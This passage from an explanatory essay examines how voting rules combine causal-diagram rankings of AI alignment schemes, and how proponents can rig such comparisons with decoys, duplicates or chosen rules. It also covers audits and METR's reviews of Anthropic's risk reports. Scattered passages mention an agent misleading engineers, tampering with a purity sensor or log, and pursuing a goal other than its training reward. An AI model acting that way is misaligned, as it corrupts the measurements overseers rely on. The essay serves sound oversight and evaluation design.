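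Stegenga also complained that nobody has a principled way to decide what counts as a voter. Philosophers have published different lists of theoretical virtues, and anyone can split a virtue such as simplicity into several. He conceded that this may not matter to the theorem, which would hold for any reasonable list. But it can change a verdict, since adding two extra copies of G4 reverses the result between A and O.

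Boyer-Kassem proposes using grades, which fall between rankings and numbers. On each criterion, each theory gets a grade such as "Good" or "Poor" from a common scale. Under a rule called Majority Judgment, the theory with the best median grade wins. Because a theory's grade does not depend on its rivals, the rule satisfies menu independence.

Suppose the company grades a scheme "Good" under a diagram if it has no serious incentives, "Fair" if it has one and "Poor" if it has two or more.

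| Scheme | G1 | G2 | G3 | G4 | G5 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fair | Fair | Poor | Good | Good | Fair |
| O | Good | Good | Fair | Fair | Poor | Fair |
| F | Poor | Poor | Good | Good | Good | **Good** |

F wins, although it comes last under the Borda count. Three diagrams rank O above A, but the two tie because they have the same five grades in a different order.

The median limits the effect of exaggeration. However many nodes an analyst uses for G5's device, O's median stays at "Fair". But adding the link e4 to G3 would give F a third "Poor" and move it from first place to last. Boyer-Kassem notes that no rule of this kind can completely prevent people from gaining by exaggerating their grades. Majority Judgment prevents such gains for pairs of theories on which the criteria are polarised, meaning that the higher one theory's grade on a criterion, the lower the other's.

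### When pairwise majority gives a consistent ranking

A company that wants to keep Arrow's independence condition can use pairwise majority and hope that no cycle appears. In 1948 Duncan Black proved that none can appear if the number of voters is odd and their rankings are single-peaked. With three schemes, rankings are single-peaked exactly when at least one scheme never comes last. The rankings from the company's five diagrams are not single-peaked, because each scheme comes last under at least one diagram. Without the link e4 they would be, and majority would rank F first, then O, then A.

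Gordienko and colleagues, whose *Beyond Arrow* reported the cycles and reversals in rankings of language models, also tested how often such conditions hold. They paired each of 83 sets of models with each of 42 sets of three to six metrics, for a total of 3,486 settings. In 1,426 of these (41%), the metrics' rankings were single-peaked on all 57 subjects of the MMLU test.

They tested two other conditions that rule out cycles. One requires that, in every set of three or more models, some group ranks entirely above or entirely below the rest under each metric. This held on all subjects in 35% of settings. The other requires that no two metrics disagree about more than one pair of models, which held on all subjects in 13% of settings. The water company's diagrams fail both conditions.

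The 41% depends heavily on which metrics were compared. When all of them measured accuracy, the rankings were single-peaked on every subject in 411 of 415 settings. When at least one measured running time or length of output, they were single-peaked on every subject in only 1,015 of 3,071. A company usually draws several causal diagrams because people disagree about the world, so its diagrams are likely to resemble the second group of metrics more than the first.

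Majority rule can still give a consistent ranking when these conditions fail. It did so in 94% of the profiles for individual subjects, compared with 67% for random rankings, and in 81% of the profiles with one accuracy metric and two efficiency metrics. Most of the model sets had only three to five members, and larger sets met the conditions less often.

If majority produces a cycle, Gordienko and colleagues suggest looking for a model that beats every other. If there is none, they shortlist the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. They tried this on 80 datasets from OpenML, another source of benchmarks. Majority gave a consistent ranking on 40, and a single model beat all the others on 21 more. On 18 of the remaining 19, the shortlist was smaller than the full set. For the water company, the shortlist would contain all three schemes.

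### Rules that ignore duplicates

Voting theorists call a group of candidates clones if no voter ranks another candidate between them. The decoy E is a clone of A because it comes directly below A in all five diagrams. A rule is independent of clones if removing one clone never changes whether its group wins or whether any candidate outside the group wins.

*From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency*, by Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025), opens with an election whose voting rule lacked this protection. A Democrat won the 1934 race for governor of Oregon with 116,677 votes against two Republicans, who received 95,519 and 86,923.

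Single transferable vote is independent of clones. It repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places and passes each of that candidate's votes to the voter's next choice. In the water company's comparison, F is eliminated first, G3's vote passes to O, and O beats A three to two.

Ranked pairs can also be independent of clones, if it has a suitable way of breaking ties. It works through the majority victories from the largest margin to the smallest, accepting each one unless it would complete a cycle with those already accepted. In the example:

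1. A beats F by four to one, so the rule accepts A above F.
2. O beats A and F beats O, both by three to two. The rule can accept only one of these, because the two together would complete the cycle.
3. If it accepts O above A, O wins. If it accepts F above O, A wins.

The winner therefore depends on the tie-break. Berker and colleagues describe a way to break ties using one fixed voter's ranking, which keeps the rule independent of clones. The rule first considers the tied pairs that include that voter's favourite. With G1, G2, G4 or G5 as the fixed voter, O wins. With G3, which ranks F first, the rule accepts F above O and A wins, even though G3 ranks A last. A's proponent would want G3 as the fixed voter.

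A rule that is independent of clones can still elect a worse clone. In one of the paper's examples, single transferable vote elects one of two clones even though nine of the twelve voters prefer the other. If the company listed three versions of O with different purity meters, it could end up with the wrong meter.

Composition consistency, a stronger property, prevents this by requiring the result to be the same as if the rule had first chosen between groups of clones and then chosen within the winning group. Ranked pairs with a fixed tie-breaking voter has this property, but single transferable vote, the Schulze rule and Split Cycle do not. Berker and colleagues also prove that no rule that treats all voters alike can have the property if it must produce a full ranking instead of only naming winners.

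They show how to modify any rule that treats candidates alike so that it chooses winners in this way. The modified Borda count would first treat A and E as one group, which O beats three to two, so the decoy would have no effect. One drawback is that moving a scheme up in a diagram can make it lose, because the move can break up a group of clones.

The protection is also limited to clones. F is not a clone of A or O, so including it still changes the result from O to A under the modified Borda count. A proponent can also alter a duplicate until one diagram ranks a rival between it and the original, and the two then no longer count as clones.

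### Resistance to one manipulation is not resistance to another

A decoy can easily change the result of a Borda count, but by one measure the Borda count is the hardest common rule to rig. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) asked in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* how many of a benchmark's tasks a developer would have to train a model on to put it at the top of the leaderboard. They assumed that training on a task gives the model a perfect score on that task and changes nothing else.

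One of the rules compared is mean win rate, which gives a model credit on each task for the share of models it matches or beats. When there are no ties, it produces the same ranking as the Borda count. The table shows how many tasks the median model would need.

| Rule | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks) | MMLU (57 subjects) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean win rate | 22 | 44.5 |
| Arithmetic mean of scores | 13 | 16 |
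| Median score | 12 | 23 |
| Pairwise majority | 12 | 29 |

Under the arithmetic mean, a model can gain a lot by improving on a few tasks where it had scored badly. Under pairwise majority, it only has to match each rival on half the tasks. Under mean win rate, a typical model has to improve against strong rivals on almost every task.

Most models are far from the top, however, and developers whose models are already close have the most to gain. On BIG-Bench Hard, 0.33% of models could take first place with five tasks or fewer under pairwise majority, compared with 0.49% under mean win rate. The difference is within the margin of error, and it gives no evidence that mean win rate is harder for strong contenders to rig.

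Redrawing a diagram so that a favoured scheme comes first is like training a model on a benchmark task. The result from BIG-Bench Hard's leaderboard, which has 4,507 models, does not carry over to a comparison of three schemes. If F's proponent gets G1 redrawn to rank F first and leaves the other two schemes in the same order, F wins the Borda count with 6 points to A's 5 and O's 4. Under pairwise majority, F would still lose to A by three to two, so the proponent would have to redraw a second diagram to beat A.

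Benchmark designers face the same trade-off between kinds of resistance. HELM, a suite of tests for language models, originally ranked models by mean win rate. Its new leaderboard in 2025 switched to mean scores, partly because a model's win rate depends on which other models are on the leaderboard.

### Unanimity and partial rankings

A company could also accept an incomplete ranking. *Escaping Arrow's Theorem* (Holliday and Kelley 2022) notes that the unanimity rule never produces a cycle and satisfies Arrow's independence condition, but gives every voter a veto. The paper suggests this may be reasonable for small committees that value agreement. For the water company, the rule would leave every pair of schemes unranked, because the diagrams' rankings disagree on each pair. If E were included, the rule would rank A above E but leave every other pair unranked.

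Requiring a large majority instead settles more comparisons. With *n* schemes, a rule avoids cycles if it ranks one scheme above another only when more than (n − 1)/n of the diagrams do. For three schemes, the threshold is two thirds. A's four-to-one win over F exceeds it, but the two three-to-two wins do not, so the company can drop F, but the rule does not rank A against O.

This threshold brings back a menu effect. Adding two schemes, however bad, raises the threshold to 80%. A's win over F is exactly 80%, so it no longer counts and F returns. Fixing the threshold at two thirds in advance would prevent this but allow cycles on the longer menu.

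Vetoes are also hard to avoid. Holliday and Kelley cite a theorem that applies when there are at least as many schemes as diagrams. It shows that a rule gives at least one diagram a veto if it satisfies Arrow's independence condition, never produces a cycle, treats all schemes alike and never makes a scheme do worse because a diagram ranks it higher.

Holliday and Kelley prefer to relax Arrow's independence condition slightly. They suggest that one scheme's advantage over another should depend only on how the diagrams rank those two, but that how large the advantage must be to judge one scheme better may depend on the other schemes. Adding a third scheme can then suspend a verdict between the first two, but it can't reverse one.

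Split Cycle discards the narrowest victories in each majority cycle, which here are O's over A and F's over O. Only A's victory over F remains, so A and O are joint winners. Adding F therefore turns O's win over A into a draw under Split Cycle and into a defeat under the Borda count.

### Choosing a rule after seeing the rankings

Because pairwise majority gives the company a cycle, it needs some other rule, and the same five diagrams can make any of the schemes win:

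- **A** wins the Borda count, with 6 points to O's 5 and F's 4.
- **O** wins under single transferable vote.
- **F** wins on median grades.

Each rule has a respectable justification. The Borda count uses every position in every ranking, single transferable vote is unaffected by clones, and median grades satisfy menu independence. A proponent who has seen the rankings can pick the rule that produces the winner they want and cite its real merits as the reason. This doesn't require redrawing a diagram, submitting a false ranking or adding a scheme.

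### What each rule resists

The table below starts from the original five diagrams and the menu of A, O and F. The last three columns also cover adding schemes to a smaller menu. A "decoy" is a scheme that is not a clone of another, and a "duplicate" is a clone. Copies of diagrams are covered under "Add or remove diagrams".

| Rule | Redraw a diagram | Add or remove diagrams | Add a decoy | Add a duplicate scheme | Reorder the comparisons |
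|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise majority | Omitting e2 from G3 makes O beat both rivals | Two copies of G4 make A beat both rivals | A and O keep their order, but F creates a cycle | No effect on which group wins | In a cycle, the last scheme to enter wins |
| Borda count | Moving F to the top of G1 makes F win | Two copies of G3 make F win | Adding F puts A ahead of O | Adding E puts A ahead of O | No effect: all schemes are scored at once |
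| Plurality | Omitting e2 from G3 makes O win | One copy of G4 makes A win | F takes a first place from O, which leaves A and O tied | Three versions of O split its first places, so A wins | No effect: all schemes are scored at once |
| Ranked pairs | Omitting e2 from G3 makes O win outright | One copy of G4 makes A win outright | F turns O's win over A into a tie-break | No effect, with a suitable tie-break | No effect, but choosing the tie-breaking diagram can decide the result |
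| Total count | Drawing G5's device as one node makes O win | One copy of G1 makes O win | No effect: each scheme has its own total | No effect: a copy has the same total | No effect |
| Worst case | Drawing G5's device as one node makes O win | Copies have no effect, but removing G3 makes A win | No effect: each scheme has its own score | No effect: a copy has the same score | No effect |
| Median grade | Splitting G5's device has no effect, but adding e4 to G3 puts F last | Two copies of G1 make O win | No effect: each scheme has its own grades | No effect: a copy has the same grades | No effect |
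| Unanimity | One redrawn diagram can block a verdict; putting O above A takes two | Adding can only block verdicts; removing G3 puts A above F | No effect on the order of A and O | No effect on the order of A and O | No effect: unanimous rankings cannot form a cycle |

If anyone can enter a scheme but a neutral analyst draws the diagrams, median grades are a good choice, because adding schemes or changing their order cannot change how the existing schemes compare. If the set of schemes is fixed but suppliers with a stake in the result draw the diagrams, pairwise majority or ranked pairs is safer than a total count, because splitting a variable then helps a supplier only if it changes a ranking. Someone who controls which diagrams count can influence the result under every rule in the table, so a company cannot solve that problem by choosing a better rule.

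## Safeguards and how to audit a verdict

A company can make manipulation harder by settling as many choices as possible before anyone can tell which scheme those choices will help. Once it has a verdict, it can change the choices one at a time to see whether the verdict changes. Nobody seems to have published a test of these safeguards on a comparison of alignment schemes, so the evidence comes from clinical trials, rankings of AI models and outside reviews of an AI developer.

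### Dividing the work and fixing the rule

The company should start by giving four jobs to four separate groups: choosing the combining rule and the unwanted variables, admitting schemes, drawing diagrams, and auditing the result. This guards against manipulations that require influence over two jobs. For example, the decoy E helps A under the Borda count but not under pairwise majority, so A's proponent has to influence both which schemes are admitted and which rule is chosen. Dividing the work does little against manipulations that require influence over only one job, such as adding two copies of G4 to the list of diagrams. The groups are also hard to staff, because few people understand a scheme well enough to draw its diagram, and many of them helped invent it. A rich organisation can still fund people in several groups, so each group should publish who pays its members.

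The group in charge of the rule goes first and publishes the incentive test, the unwanted variables, the combining rule, the tie-breaking method and what the company will do if the majorities form a cycle. Nobody can then choose the Borda count because it elects A, or remove the rater's beliefs from the list of unwanted variables because they count against A. The drawback is that the company must accept the rule's defects, including any it failed to foresee. If it changes the rule later, it should publish the verdict under both the old and new rules.

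Medicine has tried a similar safeguard, in which researchers publicly register a clinical trial's main outcome before they know the results. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, examined 55 large American trials of drugs and supplements for cardiovascular disease. They found a significant benefit on the main outcome in 17 of the 30 trials published before 2000, the year a public registry opened, but in only 2 of the 25 published after it. The share of trials that used a placebo had not changed, and trials with industry co-sponsors were no more likely to find a benefit, so neither explains the drop. But the study compares two periods, and better standard care may also have made it harder for new treatments to show a benefit.

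Registration probably helps less in a comparison of alignment schemes than in medical research, where researchers don't know in advance how the patients will fare. A proponent who knows the schemes and the disputed links can run the path test on all sixteen combinations in an afternoon, then lobby for whichever rule usually favours A. The company can reduce this advantage by fixing the rule before it invites nominations and by using the same rule for several comparisons, since a rule that helps a proponent's scheme this year may hurt the next one.

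### Admitting schemes

The group that controls the menu should write its admission tests before it sees nominations. One reasonable test is whether the company could install the scheme. If the company would never choose an option such as "do not use an agent", this test keeps that option from changing the other schemes' regret.

Another safeguard is to require each scheme to differ from every other in its serious incentives under at least one diagram. E fails this test because it has the same serious incentives as A under all five diagrams. The three versions of O fail too, so the company would enter O once and choose a purity meter only if O won. The group can write this test in advance but cannot apply it until the diagrams exist. The main drawback is that the company can't choose between variants that differ only in price or usefulness until after their scheme has won.

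The group could also exclude any scheme that ranks below the same rival in every diagram. To pass this test, a decoy would have to beat A under at least one diagram, which would lose A a point. With one such decoy, A and O tie on the Borda count at 6 points each. With two, each beating A under one diagram, A wins by 10 to 9. The test therefore makes decoys less effective but doesn't stop them from working.

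Whoever writes the tests can use them to exclude a rival scheme without naming it. Requiring a scheme to have run at a working plant for a year excludes every new scheme, and a limit on engineers' time may exclude A.

Rivals should be able to nominate schemes, and the group should publish a reason for every exclusion. This guards against a menu that leaves out O, since O's proponent can check a stated reason such as cost. Open nominations make it easier to enter decoys, so the company might allow each organisation only one nomination. That limit is unfair to an organisation with two good schemes, and a proponent can evade it by asking a friendly organisation to nominate the decoy. Nominations should close before anyone publishes a count, so that no proponent can design an entry to fit the early results.

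### Checking the diagrams and ordering the comparisons

The people who proposed each scheme should check its diagrams. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues sought an informal check in 2019 by asking readers online whether they had represented the schemes accurately. One reader objected to their claim that a deployed agent behaves as if it were optimising its training reward, since training can produce an agent with a different goal. The researchers agreed that they should probably weaken the claim.

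This step makes it harder to draw a rival badly. But a scheme's authors have a reason to challenge links that count against it and no reason to point out missing ones. Rival authors should therefore check the same diagrams, and anyone who objects should name a change someone could make and predict its effect. If a dispute remains, the company can draw both versions. That takes more work and lets a critic add many diagrams by disputing everything, so the company needs a rule for handling duplicates.

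Where possible, the company should compare every pair of schemes, so that the order doesn't matter. The path test takes little enough work to do this even for eleven schemes, which form 55 pairs. If each comparison needs an expensive experiment, the company can draw lots for the order. This stops the proponent from choosing the order, but in the water company's cycle it gives each scheme a one in three chance of winning, whatever its merits. The company should therefore publish any cycle it finds and not present the scheme that wins under the drawn order as the safest. It should also hold the draw in public and only once, because someone who can call for another draw can keep redrawing until the scheme they favor comes last.

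### Grouping duplicate diagrams

The simplest protection against copied diagrams is to put duplicates in a group and give each group one vote. Suppose two diagrams belong together when every scheme has the same unwanted incentives under both, with the sensor and the log counted as one device. The five diagrams then form three groups:

- {G1, G2} favours O.
- {G3} favours O.
- {G4, G5} favours A.

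O wins two to one. If A's proponent adds two copies of G4, the copies join the third group and O still wins two to one. If each diagram had its own vote, A would then win four to three.

A different definition of a duplicate can reverse the verdict. G1, G2 and G3 all contain e1, the link from the agent's action to the rater's beliefs. A's proponent could argue that all three are about the same worry, a misled engineer, and should share one vote. If G4 and G5 still count separately because only one of them splits the device, A wins two to one. The company therefore has to publish its definition before anyone draws a diagram, and even then a proponent may guess which definition will help.

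The schemes on the menu can also change how the diagrams are grouped. The more careful proponent of A described earlier added two new diagrams instead of copies. One contains e2 and e4, and the other contains e1 and e2 with the device split in two. If the company compares only A and O, the first diagram has the same incentives as G4, so it joins G4's group. The second diagram forms a new group, but A and O tie there once the device counts as one variable, so O still wins two to one. If F is also on the menu, e4 matters, so the first diagram forms its own group too, and the result is a two-all draw.

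Grouping can discard evidence even when nobody is cheating. If five experts independently draw the same diagram, their agreement is some evidence that it is right, but the group still gets one vote. The company can give a more plausible group more weight, although the experts' stated weights may depend on how the company lists the possibilities.

*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) presents a way to handle near-duplicates without drawing a sharp line between duplicates and distinct items. It applies to training on human preferences, where a dataset may contain many nearly identical answers. The method weights each answer by the share of all possible answers that are closer to it than to any other answer in the dataset. In the paper's example, three answers at three corners of a square have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a fourth answer close to the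 third changes the first two weights to 0.34 and 0.24, and the two near-duplicates together get the remaining 0.42.

Procaccia and colleagues proved that, with these weights, adding a near-duplicate changes the learned rewards arbitrarily little if it is close enough to the original and the data accurately reflect people's preferences. They also tried the method on descriptions of Paris, with a language model standing in for human judges. Adding near-duplicates changed the highest-rewarded topic from romance to art under the standard method, but hardly changed the rewards under the weighted method. They built this case to show the problem and do not claim to know how common it is.

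The method can be adapted to causal diagrams. The four disputed links have sixteen possible combinations, and the distance between two combinations is the number of links on which they differ. Each combination is assigned to the nearest diagram, or split equally if several diagrams tie for nearest. G4 and G5 contain the same links, so they count as one diagram.

| Diagram | Nearest combinations, out of 16 | Ranks higher |
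|---|---|---|
| G1 | 4 | O |
| G2 | 3⅔ | O |
| G3 | 3⅔ | O |
| G4 and G5 together | 4⅔ | A |

O has 71% of the weight and A has 29%. Copies of G4 have no effect. The careful proponent's two new diagrams reduce O's share to 53%, but O still wins.

Someone still has to choose the distance and the set of possibilities. If a proponent splits one link into two, for instance by asking separately about tampering with the sensor and with the log, the distances change, and so do the weights. The method also treats all sixteen combinations as equally important, however implausible some are. In the Paris example, Procaccia and colleagues got similar results with several definitions of the space of possible answers, but results for diagrams may still depend on the definition.

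### Defences from AI leaderboards

Hays and colleagues, who showed that AI companies can gain by entering copies of their models on a leaderboard, also designed a defence called You-Rank-We-Rank. Each company ranks its own models before the votes come in. The leaderboard then caps each model's score at the lowest score among the models its company ranked above it. No copy can therefore score higher than the copy the company ranked first. Because the company chooses that copy before seeing the votes, entering more copies no longer gives it more chances of a high score by luck. The method works without identifying which models are copies.

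They proved that a company can gain little by doing anything other than entering each distinct model once, and that the possible gain shrinks as votes accumulate. In their simulations, the average gain from entering up to five copies was close to zero, though an extra copy still moved a few models up by about two places. The rankings also became more accurate, unless companies were very poor judges of their own models.

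You-Rank-We-Rank does not stop the decoy. A's proponent would truthfully rank A ahead of E, but E already ranks below A in every diagram, so the correction would change nothing and A would still win the Borda count. The remaining gains in the simulations have a similar cause, since a new entry changes the competition for all the other entries.

The mechanism would help against mistakes in drawing. In the earlier example of an analyst who overlooks a path in 20% of drawings, entering three near-identical versions raised the chance of an undeserved low count to 49%. If the proponent has to rank the versions in advance, and no version can have a lower count than one ranked ahead of it, only a mistake in drawing the top-ranked version can give the set an undeserved low count. The chance then falls back to 20%. Hays and colleagues warn that the defence may fail if companies can keep adding entries.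 A company could enter one copy, see how it does, and then rank a new copy above it. This is another reason to close nominations before publishing any counts.

Fleisig and colleagues propose several defences for the same kind of leaderboard. The most developed defence replaces the Borda count's points with harmonic points, which are 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. Kiribati has used the ordinary Borda count in some elections, and Nauru has used the harmonic version. According to research that Fleisig and colleagues cite, tactical nominations have worked in Kiribati but seem far less effective in Nauru. When they adapted the idea to AI rankings, the largest gain from adding copies of other models fell from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose from 2.74 places to 2.81.

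Harmonic points would help the water company against the decoy:

| Menu | A's points | O's points |
|---|---|---|
| A and O | 3.50 | **4.00** |
| A, O and the decoy E | 3.50 | **3.67** |
| A, O and F | **3.33** | 3.17 |
| A and three identical versions of O | **2.75** | 2.56 each |

O now still wins when one decoy is added, but a second decoy of the same kind produces a tie and a third makes A win. If at least twice as many diagrams rank O above A as rank A above O, no number of these decoys can put A ahead. But adding F still puts A ahead, and three identical versions of O that share their points equally lose to A, though each would beat A by 8 points to 6 under the ordinary Borda count. The harmonic rule is therefore a reasonable choice if decoys are the main worry, but a poor one if rivals may enter in several versions.

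Two of their other suggestions transfer more easily. To stop people from flooding a leaderboard with questions that suit one model, they suggest clustering the questions and giving each cluster equal weight, which is the same idea as grouping diagrams. They also suggest looking for voters whose votes always help the same model, because honest votes on unrelated models should sometimes help it and sometimes hurt it. Similarly, the company can record who proposed each scheme, diagram and link, then recalculate the verdict without each contributor's proposals. This would flag a contributor like the supplier of G3, whose missing link changes the winner. It would also flag an honest contributor whose evidence changes the winner, so a flag only shows which contributions to check.

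### Auditing a finished verdict

An auditor should be able to repeat the whole comparison from the published diagrams, list of unwanted variables and combining rule. The audit has five parts:

1. Leave out each scheme in turn, then each diagram.
2. Find the fewest additions, removals or changed links that reverse the verdict.
3. Compare the schemes pair by pair in every order.
4. Apply several combining rules.
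5. Report which pairwise results survive.

The calculations take a computer a moment for a menu of this size. Here is what they reveal about A's decoy victory, in which A had 7 Borda points, O had 6 and E had 2:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Leave out E | O wins, 3–2 |
| Leave out O | A wins, 5–0 |
| Leave out A | O wins, 3–2 |
| Leave out G1, G2 or G3 | A wins, 6–4 |
| Leave out G4 or G5 | O wins, 6–5 |
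| Add one copy of G1 | A and O tie, 8–8 |
| Add two copies of G1 | O wins, 10–9 |
| Change one link in G4 (add e1, add e3 or remove e2) | O wins, 7–6 |
| Compare pair by pair, in any order | O wins |
| Pairwise majority, plurality, single transferable vote or ranked pairs | O wins |
| Minimax regret | A wins |
| Total count, worst case or median grade | A and O tie |

The first row reveals the decoy, since removing a scheme that came last changes the winner. A also wins only when both G4 and G5 are included, and these represent the same claim about the world. Among the rules that use only rankings, A wins only under the Borda count.

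O beats A by three diagrams to two, but the audit does not prove that O is better, because leaving out any one of G1, G2 and G3 produces a tie, as does removing e1 from G1 alone. Only the ranking of A above E holds in every test. A fair report would rule out E and say that O has a narrow lead over A, and that this lead depends on whether the agent can mislead the engineer and whether it can reach the device.

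Fleisig and colleagues ran the first part of such an audit on their leaderboard by removing one AI model at a time. For 38% of the models, including or removing a single other model boosted them more than removing the same number of votes at random could. A causal comparison doesn't need random removal as a control, because leaving out a scheme removes no information about the others. Any change in their order therefore comes from the rule.

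An audit can be manipulated too. An auditor who may add any diagram can overturn almost any verdict, so the changes should come from a published list of defensible diagrams and links. The auditor also chooses which rules to try. Reporting that A wins under only two rules out of ten can make A look weaker than it is, because several of those rules are similar, just as several diagrams can be. A strict audit will also leave many comparisons unsettled. If the company keeps its present scheme in those cases, that scheme's proponent will want the audit to be as strict as possible.

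### What an auditor needs to see

An auditor who works only from published material can miss what a supplier has withheld. Anthropic, an AI developer, has let outside reviewers read more than the public can. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published with redactions, the company argued that the expected harm from known misalignment in its models was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that part of the report for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version and describe their review as relatively lightweight. An internal report may be fuller than the public one, but it is still the company's own account of its evidence.

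The water company could face the same problem with e2. Whether an agent can reach the measuring device depends partly on how well the supplier has secured it, and the supplier holds the records of past failures. An auditor who sees only a summary might leave the link out.

Anthropic's terms of access let it veto publication of that review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues say its feedback led only to minor changes and did not change their conclusions. A veto right is a weakness even if the company never uses it, because readers cannot tell whether the company has blocked other reviews.

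Under the terms of METR's next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic could again redact non-public information, but METR could now disclose the fact of the redactions and whether any finding depended heavily on what was missing. Readers can then tell how large the gap is, though they still can't see the missing information. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The public report had said that AI sped up Anthropic's research by less than a factor of two, while the private one said a larger speed-up was plausible. An Anthropic co-founder acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other laboratories go faster. A firm that sells predictors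 or purity meters could make a similar argument for withholding its trade secrets.

A company that hires an auditor should therefore give up any veto and let the auditor see withheld records and say which conclusions depend on them. It should also publish what changed between drafts. METR (2026) did this for its review of an earlier Anthropic report, issuing the original and updated versions with an appendix on the differences. For causal diagrams, the equivalent is to keep each earlier version and record who asked for each change.

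These reviews show that the terms of access can differ even between two reviews of the same report. They cover one developer, none of them ranks alignment schemes, and they don't measure how often fuller access changes a reviewer's judgement.

### Who chooses the choosers

Every safeguard so far gives some choice to a person or group, and somebody has to appoint them. Even if A's proponent has no say over the diagrams, they may still suggest who draws them. Letting the proponents vote on the voting rule does not help, because A's proponent would vote for the Borda count, O's for single transferable vote and F's for median grades.

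An algorithm can make some of these choices. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2026) tested algorithms that choose which task to use next and which two AI agents to compare on it. When the tasks disagreed strongly with the correct overall ranking, choosing them by proportional representation reduced ranking errors faster. But people first had to choose the pool of tasks, and an algorithm that picked causal diagrams would likewise depend on whoever supplied the pool of diagrams. Measuring the errors also required a reference ranking, and no such ranking exists for alignment schemes.

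A more practical approach is to publish a list of qualified people, let each proponent strike out a fixed number of names, and fill the groups at random from the rest. This limits how much any one proponent can shape a group, but whoever writes the list can include more allies than rivals can strike out. Having a committee choose the list leaves the same problem, because whoever appoints the committee can fill it with allies.

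The company can stop checking any result that survives the audit. A ranks above E under all five diagrams, so that result does not depend on who grouped the diagrams or chose the rule. The comparison between A and O does, because one grouping gives O a two-to-one win and another gives A a two-to-one win. Appointing a better committee would not settle that comparison, and the company would learn more by testing whether a persuasive plan can mislead its engineers.
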